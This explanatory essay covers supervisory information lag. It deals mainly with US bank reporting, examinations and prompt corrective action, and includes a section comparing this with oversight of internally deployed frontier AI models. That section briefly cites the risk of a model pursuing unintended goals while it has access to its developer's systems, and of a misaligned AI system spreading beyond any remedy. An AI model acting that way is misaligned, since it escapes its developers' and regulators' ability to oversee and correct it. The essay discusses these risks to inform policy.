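# How reporting schedules and internal use of AI models delay what supervisors know

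## From a change inside a firm to a supervisor's decision

Supervisory information lag is the time between a change inside a firm and when its supervisor learns of it. The lag matters wherever a public authority watches private firms for signs of danger and can step in. US bank supervisors have done this for generations. Since 2025, a few governments have also begun to require regular information from the companies that build the most capable AI models.

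Supervisors often tie intervention to a trigger, a measured level or an event at which they must or may step in. For example, a bank's capital might fall below a fixed ratio, or an AI model might pass a test of skill at breaking into computers. But a trigger works only on information supervisors have received. If the latest capital figure describes a bank as it stood ten weeks ago, a breach that happened nine weeks ago has not yet triggered intervention.

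### The steps in between

A large borrower stops paying, or a model gains a new ability. Someone at the firm has to notice and measure the change, which can take a day, or months if nobody is looking in the right place. If the firm reports on fixed dates, the measurement then waits for the next one. The time between one report date and the next is the reporting interval. After the report date, the firm compiles its figures and sends them to the supervisor. The filing delay is the time between the date a report describes and the date the supervisor receives it. For US banks, the main such report is the Call Report, a statement of condition and income that every insured bank files each quarter, some weeks after the quarter ends. An official reads and checks the filing, and then the agency decides what to do and does it.

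Everything up to the reading and checking belongs to the information lag. The action lag is the time between the supervisor's learning of a change and its doing something about it. Against both stands the lead time, which runs from the day an indicator crosses its trigger to the harm that the trigger should prevent. What remains is the usable lead time:

usable lead time = lead time − information lag − action lag

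Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm's indicator crosses its trigger on day 0 and that serious harm will follow on day 150 unless someone intervenes. The firm's staff measure the change on day 12. The next report date falls on day 45, the filing is due and arrives on day 75, and an official has read and checked it by day 85. The firm has therefore known about the change for 73 days longer than its supervisor. The agency takes another 40 days, until day 125, to agree on an order and deliver it. That leaves 150 − 85 − 40 = 25 days for the order to take effect before the harm occurs.

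In the same example, the supervisor would gain 14 days if the firm filed two weeks sooner and the official read the filing as quickly as before. It would gain 30 days if it had settled its response in advance and so needed 10 days rather than 40. An indicator that crossed its trigger a month earlier would also add about 30 days, without anyone working faster. But if the lead time were 100 days, the order in this example would reach the firm 25 days after the harm.

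### What bank supervisors are protecting

A bank takes deposits and lends most of the money out. If enough borrowers default, it cannot repay its depositors. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) covers deposits up to a limit, so a failed bank's losses can fall on the public insurance fund as well as on the bank's owners. A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. This is in effect the owners' stake, and it absorbs losses before the insurance fund does. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) describes capital rules as a way of making owners, rather than the safety net, bear the initial risk of loss.

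The federal agencies that set and enforce these rules are the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. Their examiners inspect banks and give each a confidential CAMELS rating, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), for its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. A worse rating generally brings stronger measures, but how soon they come has long depended on officials' judgment.

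That judgment had a poor record by the start of the 1990s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 72 cases in its 1991 report *Bank Supervision* and concluded that regulators should have used stronger measures in 37. Regulators had often identified the problems but left many unresolved, because they had wide discretion and a habit of cooperating with troubled banks. In these cases they had the information, but the action lag described above was too long.

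### Prompt corrective action

Congress responded in the same year with prompt corrective action, a rule that imposes stricter measures on a bank as its capital falls through fixed levels. Its purpose, under the U.S. Code's *Prompt corrective action* section, is to resolve banks' problems at the least possible long-term loss to the insurance fund. The rule sorts banks into five categories by several capital ratios. One ratio divides total capital by risk-weighted assets. Safer assets count for less in that total, so a Treasury bond counts for nothing, while most loans to companies count in full. Another, the leverage ratio, divides a narrower measure of capital by unweighted assets.

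| Category | Total capital to risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 10% or more | 5% or more | No action over capital |
| Adequately capitalized | 8% or more | 4% or more | No action over capital |
| Undercapitalized | Below 8% | Below 4% | No dividends; a plan to restore capital within 45 days; limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
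| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 6% | Below 3% | Further measures, which can include a sale of shares to raise capital and limits on the interest paid to depositors |
| Critically undercapitalized | Not used | Not used; the test is tangible equity at or below 2% of total assets | Bans on certain transactions and on excessive bonuses; the FDIC may take over the bank and sell or liquidate it |

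Missing even one ratio drops a bank out of the top two categories and makes it undercapitalized.

The rule shortens the action lag because Congress made part of the decision in advance. It shortens the information lag much less. Under the regulation for national banks in the eCFR, the online edition of federal rules, a bank legally enters a capital category when it has notice of it, for instance when a Call Report falls due or when examiners deliver their final report. If the invented firm above were a national bank, it would have 45 days to produce a plan, counted from day 75, when the filing was due. The supervisor would receive the plan by day 120, 30 days before the harm.

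Prompt corrective action also doesn't help when a bank's capital is slow to reflect its problems. More than 300 insured institutions failed between 2007 and mid-2011, at an estimated cost to the insurance fund of almost $60 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011). The rule was in force throughout. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within two days of each other. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) puts the common equity ratio at the end of 2022 at 12 percent for Silicon Valley Bank's holding company and 10 percent for Signature. A bank needs only 6.5 percent on that measure to count as well capitalized, and the rule gave supervisors no lead time because the ratios never crossed its trigger.

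Examiners at both banks had nonetheless seen weaknesses that later contributed to the failures. At Silicon Valley Bank, they recorded concerns about liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) and risk management as early as 2018. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not completed it when the bank failed eight months later. At Signature, recommendations on liquidity that the FDIC made in 2018 were still open in 2023, and the agency issued an enforcement action one day before the bank failed. GAO asked Congress to consider triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest rate risk, heavy concentration in one asset type, or poor management. FDIC officials saw merit in the idea but warned that the factors behind past crises might not matter in the next one, and Federal Reserve officials argued that more specific criteria for escalation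 would limit examiners who face new kinds of risk. These are fair worries about which indicator to choose, but they justify less well leaving a known concern open for five years.

### Frontier models and the case for a similar ladder

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Each law sets its own criteria for what it covers. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the EU's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic). An essay from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a statute should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Bank supervisors similarly oversee the bank as a whole rather than each loan.

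Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it. Once a model works, staff can use it to write code, analyse experiments or produce training data for the next model, even if the company never launches it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic has acknowledged wide internal use of its Mythos model during the later stages of development. Unless the company discloses such a model, outsiders may not know it exists, because there are no user complaints, press coverage or independent tests to reveal it, as there would be for a public product.

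The risks also begin before a model is released. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by the evaluation organisation METR in January 2025, gives the examples of thieves stealing the model, employees misusing it, and the model pursuing goals nobody intended while it has access to the company's systems. A safety test just before release comes too late for any of these.

Several writers have therefore proposed measures that tighten in steps, as they do for banks. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* comes closest to prompt corrective action, with standard capability thresholds and mandatory, pre-defined actions at each level of risk. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, would give officials more discretion. They would start by gathering information and spreading good practice. If serious risks appeared, they could delay a deployment,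 demand changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills argues that fixed rules quickly go out of date in a fast-moving field. He concedes that officials may use their discretion arbitrarily or become too deferential to the industry. GAO found something close to the second problem among bank regulators in 1991.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) starts from the gap between discovering a risk and acting on it, and focuses on models used internally. It borrows from Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, rather than from prompt corrective action. One of its measures scores a model by multiplying the computing power behind it by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how many systems and users it can affect. A higher score brings stronger controls, such as network isolation or compulsory audits. Controls can also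 tighten immediately if a test shows that a model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold set in advance.

Such a score would depend heavily on fresh information. A powerful model in a sealed environment scores close to zero, but its score can jump on the day an engineer connects it to other systems. Mehta would have a government coordinator recalculate the score whenever a model's reach changes and would set a small minimum score for the most capable models. But the coordinator can only recalculate after hearing of the change, so the information lag would delay the new score too.

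Mehta also lists limits of the banking analogy. No accounting identity ties a model's capability to figures that an auditor can check, and no trading partners continually reprice a developer's risk. AI capabilities change over weeks to quarters, while credit cycles take years. A central bank can lend to a bank in trouble, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a misaligned AI system that has spread. The last two differences make any loss of lead time more serious for AI, since there may be less of it to begin with and no rescue afterwards.

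### Who sees inside the firm

The comparison between the two fields often rests on the claim that bank supervisors see inside the firm between reports, whereas AI authorities learn of a model when its developer releases it.

The part about banks is well supported. Examiners of large, complex banks work throughout the year, and the agencies monitor all banks' finances remotely between examinations. On-site examinations also yield information that no filing contains. Hirtle and Lopez (1999), in *Supervisory Information and the Frequency of Bank Examinations*, give a bank's troubled assets and an examiner's view of its internal controls as examples. This information becomes less useful as the bank changes, so supervisors who learn about a bank between reports still do not always have current information.

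The claim about AI authorities was reasonable in early 2025. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent for highly advanced systems, although most of the more than 20 legal texts it examined used "deploy" in a way that could cover internal use. By 2026 the claim is only partly true. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. New York enacted a similar requirement that December. Both laws and the EU's rules also provide for reports of serious incidents, which need not wait for a product launch.

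An authority may not learn much this way. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that the two state laws call for summaries rather than the underlying test results, provide no independent way to verify them, and leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. In the EU, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators still cannot reliably determine for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or how companies use them.

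## Quarterly bank reports and the faster data beside them

The balance sheet in a Call Report describes a bank on a single day, and that day is about four months in the past by the time the next report arrives.

### From quarter-end to use

A bank's report for 30 June 2026, for example, contains a balance sheet for that date and an income statement for the period up to it. The bank also lists loans that are at least 30 days overdue and loans on which it has stopped counting unpaid interest as income. Another schedule sets out its capital and capital ratios, which supervisors need for prompt corrective action.

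The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System, and the FDIC supervises the other state banks. Almost 4,500 banks file the quarterly report, according to the agencies' *Proposed Agency Information Collection Activities; Comment Request* (2025). Banks with foreign offices use the longest version of the form, which takes an estimated 86 hours a quarter. The shortest version, for domestic banks with less than $5 billion in assets, takes about 35 hours.

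The FDIC, OCC and Federal Reserve's *Consolidated Reports of Condition and Income (Call Report) for Second Quarter 2026* (2026) gave most banks until 30 July to submit the June report electronically to the Central Data Repository. Banks with more than one foreign office had five extra days. Part of that month goes on clerical work, since some banks have told the agencies that figures do not transfer automatically from their systems to the form. Automated checks can catch totals that don't add up, but they cannot establish whether a borrower will repay.

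The filings are public, except for selected items. They also supply much of the data in the Uniform Bank Performance Report, which investors and banks can use to compare a bank with its peers.

Supervisors then look for banks that need attention. Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, describes how the Federal Reserve does this with similar quarterly statements from holding companies, the companies that own banks. Staff calculate measures of profit, liquidity and risk, rank each company against others of its size, and flag those with signs of distress. The flags help guide on-site inspections. According to the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC's *Request for Information* (2025), the agencies use Call Report data every quarter to monitor banks off-site in a comparable way, and may examine a bank sooner than planned if its figures are getting worse.

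On 30 July the June figures are 30 days old. The September report isn't due until 30 October, so on 29 October the June figures, now 121 days old, may still be the latest that supervisors have. For a bank with the later deadline, the two ages are 35 and 126 days.

A loss that a bank records on 1 July takes up to 121 days to reach its supervisor in a Call Report, while one recorded on 30 September takes up to 30. If losses are equally likely on every day of the quarter, the average wait is about two and a half months. These figures assume that the bank recognises each loss at once and files on the last permitted day, and they exclude the time an official needs to read the report.

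### How the calendar enters prompt corrective action

A bank's capital ratio can fall below a legal threshold months before its capital category changes, because the category changes only when the bank has notice. For national banks, eCFR's *Notice of capital category* treats the bank as having notice on the date its Call Report is due, so filing a week early does not by itself make the change happen sooner.

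A final examination report or a written notice from the agency can change a bank's capital category between filings. The Code of Federal Regulations (2008) sets the same rule for state banks in the Federal Reserve System, as does the FDIC's regulation under the prompt corrective action section of the U.S. Code for the banks the FDIC supervises.

The date matters because it starts the mandatory restrictions. Under eCFR's *Mandatory and discretionary supervisory actions under section 38*, they apply to a state bank in the Federal Reserve System as soon as it has, or legally counts as having, notice that it is undercapitalized. Before then, the rule's automatic limits on growth and new branches don't apply, even if the bank's managers already know the ratio is too low. Supervisors can still use their general powers against unsafe practices, but they have to decide to do so.

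The regulations require a bank to notify its supervisor in writing within 15 calendar days of a material event that would put it in a lower category than its last Call Report or examination did. The agency then decides whether to change the category, but the regulations set no deadline for that decision.

Suppose the total capital ratio of an FDIC-supervised bank drops below 8 percent on 8 July 2026. The table compares a drop caused by one large loss with one caused by many small losses, assuming the bank sends no early notice and no examiner or official intervenes between reports.

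| Step | One large loss | Many small losses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor learns of the drop | By 23 July, day 15 | 30 October, day 114, if the bank files on the due date |
| Bank legally becomes undercapitalized | When the FDIC gives written notice | 30 October, day 114 |
| Bank's plan to restore capital is due | 45 days after that notice | 14 December, day 159 |
| FDIC's answer to the plan is due | Within 60 days of receiving it | 12 February 2027, day 219 |

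In this example, the 15-day duty shortens the information lag by up to 99 days, but it applies only when a bank falls into a lower capital category. A bank whose total capital ratio falls from 14 percent to 10.1 percent can remain well capitalized and does not have to give notice, even though it has lost most of its cushion above the 10 percent line. It is also unclear when a long run of small losses becomes a "material event", and the duty does not cover losses that a bank has not yet acknowledged internally.

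The FDIC can also consider more than capital ratios. It may reclassify a well capitalized bank as adequately capitalized, or apply some of the next lower category's restrictions to a weaker bank. It can do this if it finds, after giving the bank a chance of a hearing, that the bank is in an unsafe condition, or if the bank has not corrected a poor examination rating for asset quality, management, earnings or liquidity. This power partly meets GAO's request that Congress consider non-capital triggers, but the FDIC does not have to use it.

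### What the quarterly figures can miss

Loan losses are a major cause of bank failures, and most loans have no market price an outsider could look up. A Call Report shows an official how many loans the bank describes as overdue. Someone has to read the loan files to find out whether that description is right and whether the bank has set aside enough for losses.

Gilbert tried to measure how much examiners added to the reports in *Implications of Annual Examinations for the Bank Insurance Fund* (1993). From 815 banks that failed between 1985 and 1990, he selected 473 that had been downgraded to a rating of 4 or 5, the two worst scores, and had stayed open for at least a year afterward. He then used each bank's Call Reports to track its equity as a share of total assets in the quarters around the examination that led to the downgrade.

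In the quarter of the examination, the ratio fell by an average of 1.31 percentage points, far more than in the neighbouring quarters. A bank that started at 5 percent would have ended that quarter at 3.69 percent. Today a bank becomes undercapitalized when its leverage ratio, a similar measure, falls below 4 percent. The size of the drop suggests that the banks had to set aside much more for bad loans once examiners had reviewed the files. Reported bad loans also rose faster in the two quarters after the examination than before it.

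The Call Reports gave some warning, as the equity ratio fell in each of the three quarters before the examination. Still, most of the failed banks reported low capital only after an examination had led to a downgrade. If supervisors sent examiners sooner to banks that were deteriorating quickly, some of the sudden drop may have appeared even without an examination. Nearly all the failed banks were also small, with less than $100 million in assets, and all of them failed before prompt corrective action existed. Gilbert's figures are therefore good evidence that reported capital can lag behind the condition of the loans, but a poor guide to how large the gap would be at a big bank today.

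A fixed report date also allows window dressing. A bank knows in advance which day's balance sheet its supervisor will see, so it can shrink certain positions just before that day and rebuild them afterwards. Suppose a bank has $4.5 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets, a ratio of 4.5 percent. For the last two days of a 92-day quarter, it lets $15 billion of short-term lending run off and repays the money that funded it. Its assets at quarter-end are then $85 billion and its ratio is 5.3 percent, so it appears to meet the 5 percent threshold for a well capitalized bank.

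The leverage test largely defeats this manoeuvre because the FDIC's regulation measures total assets as an average over the quarter. Averaged over all 92 days, the bank's assets are about $99.7 billion and its ratio is still 4.5 percent. The FDIC may choose to use quarter-end assets instead. The balance sheet would still show $15 billion less short-term borrowing than the bank normally carried, so a supervisor relying on it would underestimate the risk of lenders suddenly withdrawing. Daily data show both the dip in borrowing and the recovery.

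### Daily and monthly liquidity reports

Supervisors receive daily data from the largest banks. The financial crisis of 2007–2009 showed that they lacked timely information on which firms were running short of cash, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve created form FR 2052a to supply it. The Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report* lists ten groups of data on the form, including assets that the firm could sell or pledge for cash, deposits, short-term borrowing against securities, and payments due on derivatives. Firms break the figures down by when money is due to come in or go out. They also report separately for important subsidiaries, because cash in one part of a group cannot always move to another.

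The form is for banking organisations with at least $100 billion in assets, or in US assets if they are foreign. The Federal Reserve's *Complex Institution Liquidity Monitoring Report* page divides them by the Federal Reserve's own categories of size and risk:

- Global systemically important US banks and all Category II firms, the next tier down, report every business day.
- Category III firms report every business day if they have $75 billion or more in short-term wholesale funding, which is money borrowed for short periods mainly from other institutions. Otherwise they report monthly.
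- Category IV firms, the lowest tier covered, report monthly.

The original instructions from the Federal Reserve (2014) set the deadline at 10 a.m. two business days after the date the figures describe, so Tuesday's position would reach the supervisor by Thursday morning. The delay for a Call Report is 30 days.

A monthly report helps much less in a run, which can begin and end between two filings, as the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank did. The Federal Reserve may demand more frequent data from monthly filers during periods of stress, but to use that power in time, it has to detect the stress from other sources before the next report arrives.

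Reporting this quickly takes many hours of work. The Federal Reserve's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the form's 18 daily filers and 23 monthly filers together spend 1.03 million hours a year on it. The daily filers account for almost all of that, at roughly 55,000 hours each. The agencies estimate that all Call Report filers together spend about 726,000 hours a year.

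FR 2052a also covers only part of what supervisors need. It reports on cash and funding, so a bank with plenty of both could file it every day without revealing that its loans were going bad. Each firm's data are confidential, unlike most of the Call Report, so investors and researchers cannot check what supervisors see. For small banks, even supervisors have no such data.

### The proposal to streamline the Call Report

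The agencies have been considering whether banks should report less. In December 2025 they published 21 questions on streamlining the Call Report, with comments due by 30 January 2026. They must review the report's contents every five years, and some banks had complained that it went beyond what supervision required.

The agencies asked which items they could collect less often with little effect on users, and whether they needed to collect any items more often. Banks with less than $5 billion in assets can already file a shorter report in the first and third quarters if they meet certain other conditions. The agencies asked whether to shorten that report further and whether to offer it to larger banks.

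Data that a bank reports only in June and December gets much older than quarterly data, because the reporting interval doubles while the filing delay stays the same. The June figure would still be the latest on 29 January, the day before the next filing was due, and would be 213 days old.

The agencies acknowledged that some adverse trends appear only in detailed data and may be harder to see if the data come less often. They said less reporting could therefore mean more examinations or other contact with the bank, and asked how to balance the two. A small bank might not gain much from this trade-off. By the official estimate, it spends about 140 hours a year on the short form, and an extra visit from examiners would also take staff time.

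An earlier cut in reporting suggests what can follow. In March 2006 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold above which holding companies had to file detailed quarterly statements from $150 million to $500 million. Around 1,300 companies moved to a much shorter form, and the two affected comparison groups shrank from a total of 1,425 companies to 172. Bisetti used data from 2004 to 2007 to compare 108 listed companies that fell below the new threshold with 100 somewhat larger ones. The ratio of the smaller companies' equity market value to its book value fell by 7 percent relative to the larger companies. The smaller companies' spending on outside professionals rose by 25 percent, mostly for work on internal controls.

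When funding became more expensive in 2007, the less supervised companies also set aside less for loan losses than their circumstances seemed to warrant. Bisetti interprets this as an attempt to protect reported profits. Companies that voluntarily kept filing the long form lost a similar amount of value, which he takes as a sign that weaker supervision, rather than the loss of public information, reduced companies' value. The study doesn't measure whether the Federal Reserve took longer to discover failing banks, but it suggests that managers report less candidly when they expect less scrutiny. If so, the remaining figures would become less reliable as well as older.

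Community banks nevertheless want the cuts to go further. Their trade association, ICBA, asked the Federal Reserve in July 2025 for a "true short-form call report", according to its *Regulators seek input on streamlining call report* (2025). On 2 July 2026 the agencies told banks that they were still reviewing the comments and planned to publish proposed revisions, which would also draw on the statutory review due in 2027. The agencies' timetable keeps the 30-day deadline at least through the March 2027 report.

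## On-site examination and how quickly its findings go stale

Examiners visit a bank to check its Call Reports against the underlying records and to judge matters that forms don't cover well, such as whether its controls would catch a bad loan early.

### What an examination adds

According to Hirtle and Lopez, an examination produces a CAMELS rating, a detailed report on the bank's activities and management, recommendations for change, and working papers that record how the examiners reached their conclusions. Only agency staff and the bank's senior managers know the rating. A rating of 2 means the bank is sound but has modest weaknesses, a 3 gives cause for concern, and a 5 means the bank is very likely to fail soon.

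Examinations also lead banks to revise their public figures. Gilbert's evidence on small banks of the 1980s had suggested this, and *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found the same in confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations between 2000 and 2023. Banks often revise a Call Report after filing it. They become much more likely to revise their income or equity in the month of an examination, and the likelihood returns to normal about six months later. Among banks within a year of failure, 30 percent revised their equity downward in the quarter after an examination, while 2 percent revised it upward. Such revisions account for up to half of the fall in a bank's capital ratio in the five years before it fails.

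At least some of the corrections banks make after an examination result from what the examiners do, rather than from banks saving them up until the examiners have left. Correia and colleagues tested this at state-chartered banks where federal and state examiners take turns on a schedule that the bank knows in advance. Corrections rose more after federal examinations than after state ones, and earlier research had found federal examiners to be stricter.

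Examiners rate a bank on its finances as of a particular date, and the work then takes a median of 24 days. When the bank receives its rating, the finances it is based on are therefore already several weeks old.

### How often examiners come

Resident examiners, who work at one bank all year, are the exception. The OCC placed them in the 11 largest multinational banks in 1986 and in some larger regional banks from the early 1990s. Today banks with $10 billion or more in assets have either regular joint examinations or continuous ones. In a continuous examination, a dedicated team examines one part of the bank's business at a time over the year.

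For other banks, the 1991 Act that created prompt corrective action also requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Frequency of examination* (2023) allows 18 months for certain small banks. To qualify, a state bank in the Federal Reserve System must be well capitalized, be rated 1 or 2 both overall and for management, and be free of formal enforcement orders, according to Sheppard's *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion* (2026). It must also meet a condition on recent changes of control.

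Correia and colleagues found that, across all banks, examinations lasted an average of 31 days, with an average of 415 days between them. A typical bank was therefore being examined about 7 percent of the time.

Suppose a bank's lending controls begin to fail on a random day, and nothing shows up in its Call Reports. If visits are evenly spaced, examiners will arrive six months later on average under the 12-month cycle and nine months later under the 18-month cycle, and the longest possible waits are the full 12 and 18 months. A loan loss takes about two and a half months on average to appear in a Call Report, so supervisors learn much later about problems that only examiners can find.

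Congress set the examination cycle in law after a decade in which the agencies had let it lengthen. In the late 1970s, the OCC and the FDIC came to believe that fuller Call Reports and better computer models would let them monitor apparently sound banks from a distance. According to the FDIC's *Bank Examination and Enforcement* (1997), the average gap between examinations then rose from 379 days in 1979 to 609 in 1986, and from 392 days to 845 for banks with the best rating. The number of federal and state examiners fell by 14 percent between 1979 and 1984, and the number of banks rated 4 or 5 rose from 217 in 1980 to 1,140 in 1985.

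At the end of 1986, the FDIC supervised 1,814 commercial banks that had gone three years without an examination. By then it had begun to shorten the intervals between examinations again, partly because some troubled banks had recently held good ratings.

### How long a rating stays useful

The uneven intervals between examinations in the 1980s let economists measure how quickly a rating goes out of date. Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, compared examiners' ratings with a statistical model that used only Call Report data. (The rating was called CAMEL because it had five components until 1997.) The model combined seven figures, each as a share of the bank's assets: equity, income, investment securities, large certificates of deposit, foreclosed property, and two measures of bad loans.

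Cole and Gunther first estimated how these figures at the end of 1985 related to later failures. They then applied the model to the figures for the end of 1987 to predict which banks would fail between April 1988 and March 1990. Of the 9,880 banks in their sample, 244 failed in that period. For each method, they counted how many of those failures were among the worst-scoring tenth of banks. A random tenth would include about 10 percent of them.

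| Age of the ratings included | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Up to two quarters | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Up to three quarters | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Up to four quarters | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any age | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| More than four quarters only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

Ratings from the last two quarters did about as well as the model, but the model was clearly better once the sample included ratings from three quarters back. The published version, *Predicting Bank Failures* (Cole and Gunther, 1998), likewise found that a rating becomes noticeably less informative from the second or third quarter after examiners assign it.

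The comparison is somewhat unfair to the examiners. They give ratings to summarise a bank's condition, not to predict failure, and a five-point scale cannot rank thousands of banks. Cole and Gunther had to break ties by averaging the component scores. The last row of the table probably also exaggerates the decay. In the 1980s the agencies waited longest to re-examine their best-rated banks, so many of the oldest ratings were good ones and would differ too little to distinguish the banks that later failed from the rest.

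Cole and Gunther concluded that the agencies should use models alongside examinations, not instead of them. Examinations improve the model's predictions, because when examiners make a bank recognise its losses, its next Call Report becomes more accurate.

Hirtle and Lopez asked whether an old examination rating still adds information once a supervisor has the latest Call Report. They used about 49,000 full examinations from 1989 to 1995 to build two models that predicted a bank's next rating. One used mainly Call Report data, and the other added the bank's previous rating, with a weight that depended on its age. They fitted both models to one year's examinations and used them to forecast the next year's ratings.

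Each model gave a probability to each of the five possible ratings. Its score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the rating that examiners then assigned. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gave the actual rating an 80 percent chance scores 0.22, and one that gave it a 40 percent chance scores 0.92.

In 1990 and 1991, when many banks were under strain, the previous rating improved the forecasts until it was 6 to 7 quarters old. In later years it helped for 10 to 12 quarters. For banks whose previous rating was 3, 4 or 5, it stopped helping after 3 to 6 quarters. In the 1990 data, when the previous rating was no more than 6 quarters old, the model that included it was right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the model without it. When the rating was older, both models were right about 40 percent of the time.

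Lopez (1999), in *How Frequently Should Banks Be Examined?*, points out that these are upper limits, because the old information is worth nothing by the end of the range and examiners should return before then. He considers the annual examination in the 1991 Act reasonable, especially for weak banks.

The two studies give different estimates of how long a rating stays useful, six months and up to three years, because they measured different things. Cole and Gunther tested whether the rating predicted failure better than Call Report data did, while Hirtle and Lopez tested whether it helped a supervisor who already had those data. A year-old finding that a bank checks its borrowers poorly may predict failure less well than this quarter's bad loans do, but a supervisor who has both will usually judge the bank better than one who has only the figures. The studies also predicted different outcomes.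 Cole and Gunther predicted failures, which happen mostly at weak banks, where Hirtle and Lopez also found that information goes stale quickly.

### What supervisors know before a bank fails

Correia and colleagues provide newer evidence on how ratings shift as banks approach failure. Their data cover around 10,000 banks, of which about 550 failed.

| Banks | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 3 | Rated 4 | Rated 5 |
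|---|---|---|---|---|
| All banks | 89% | 7% | 2% | 1% |
| Within five years of failure | 52% | 12% | 13% | 24% |
| Within one year of failure | 7% | 6% | 17% | 70% |

In the year before a bank fails, then, supervisors nearly always know it is in trouble. Correia and colleagues calculate that a model based on ratings can identify around 75 percent of the banks that will fail within a year while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of the others. To catch close to 90 percent, it has to flag about 5 percent of the others. If 20 of 4,500 banks will fail, the model can find about 15 of them with fewer than 45 false alarms, or about 18 with about 224 false alarms.

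The ratings are this accurate partly because supervisors usually decide when to close a failing bank. If they give a bank a 5 and then shut it, the rating has predicted their own decision. Over longer horizons, simple financial ratios predict failure better than ratings do. The table also shows that slightly more than half of the ratings in the last five years before failure were still 1 or 2, so they gave no warning for much of that time.

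Supervisors visit more often once they are worried about a bank. The average gap between examinations is 415 days for all banks, 256 days for banks in the last five years before failure, and 177 days for banks in their last year. The examinations also grow longer, from an average of 31 days to 51. If visits were evenly spaced, the average wait between a problem arising and the next examination would fall from about seven months to three. But more frequent visits help only at banks that supervisors have already identified as weak.

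Even then, supervisors can take a long time to act. Correia and colleagues compared similar banks that happened to have a stricter or more lenient examiner early in the 2008 financial crisis because of where they stood in the rotation between federal and state agencies. Among the banks that failed, those under stricter supervision closed about a year sooner and cost the insurance fund less. Stricter supervision also reduced lending during the crisis.

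Prompt corrective action rarely determined when supervisors acted, and they mostly relied on their other powers. More than 80 percent of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had first received some public enforcement order, but only about 25 percent had come under prompt corrective action.

### Whether closeness brings knowledge or leniency

Examiners who work in or near a bank probably learn more about it, but they might also grow too friendly with its managers. Economists call it regulatory capture when officials come to serve the interests of the firms they oversee.

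Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, in *Bank Supervision as Information Production*, studied the ratings that the Federal Reserve gives to bank holding companies. They predicted each rating from public data, which explain about 70 percent of the variation, and measured how far the actual rating departed from the prediction. The departures were 15 percent smaller when a company's headquarters was more than 50 miles from the Federal Reserve's office, and 12 percent smaller when the examination took place off-site. They were also 20 percent smaller at companies with publicly traded shares, which outsiders already know more about. This suggests that examiners close to a company learn private information and use it in their ratings.

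Favouritism would also push a rating away from the prediction, so the size of the departures alone cannot rule out capture. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners are consistently tougher than others, and that ratings tend to be lenient before crises and strict after them. Companies with an unexpectedly lenient rating had more bad loans the next year, which would be surprising if their examiners had been acting on private good news.

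None of this shows that closeness caused the leniency. Testing that directly would require following the same examiners as they spent more years with one bank, which Beyhaghi and colleagues did not do. GAO's 1991 finding that regulators had a habit of cooperating with troubled banks is consistent with closeness causing leniency, but it does not separate examiners who were close to a bank from those who were not. For now, the evidence that closeness gives examiners information is stronger than the evidence that it makes them lenient. Alternating federal and state examiners offers some protection in any case, because a second agency then looks at the same bank.

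### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had a CAMELS rating of 2 before it failed in March 2023. Correia and colleagues note that critics took this as a sign that supervisors did not know about the bank's risks. The failure was unusual, since banks rated 1 or 2 almost never fail within three years and sudden withdrawals rarely come before a closure.

According to GAO's 2024 review, examiners had been concerned about the bank's liquidity and risk management since 2018, and the Federal Reserve had still not finished its enforcement action when the bank failed. For these weaknesses, the information lag had ended years before the failure, and the remaining delay was action lag. Supervisors would have learned nothing new about these problems from a Call Report that arrived a month sooner.

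The rating may have contributed to the delay. A 2 means that a bank is fundamentally sound, so anyone who reads only the score will miss any serious gaps described in the examiners' written findings.

The run was a different problem, because it was over before the next monthly liquidity report. Daily figures would have shown the withdrawals but left supervisors very little time to respond. They had the most time in the years before the run, after examiners had found the weaknesses but before depositors reacted.

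### Changes in 2025 and 2026

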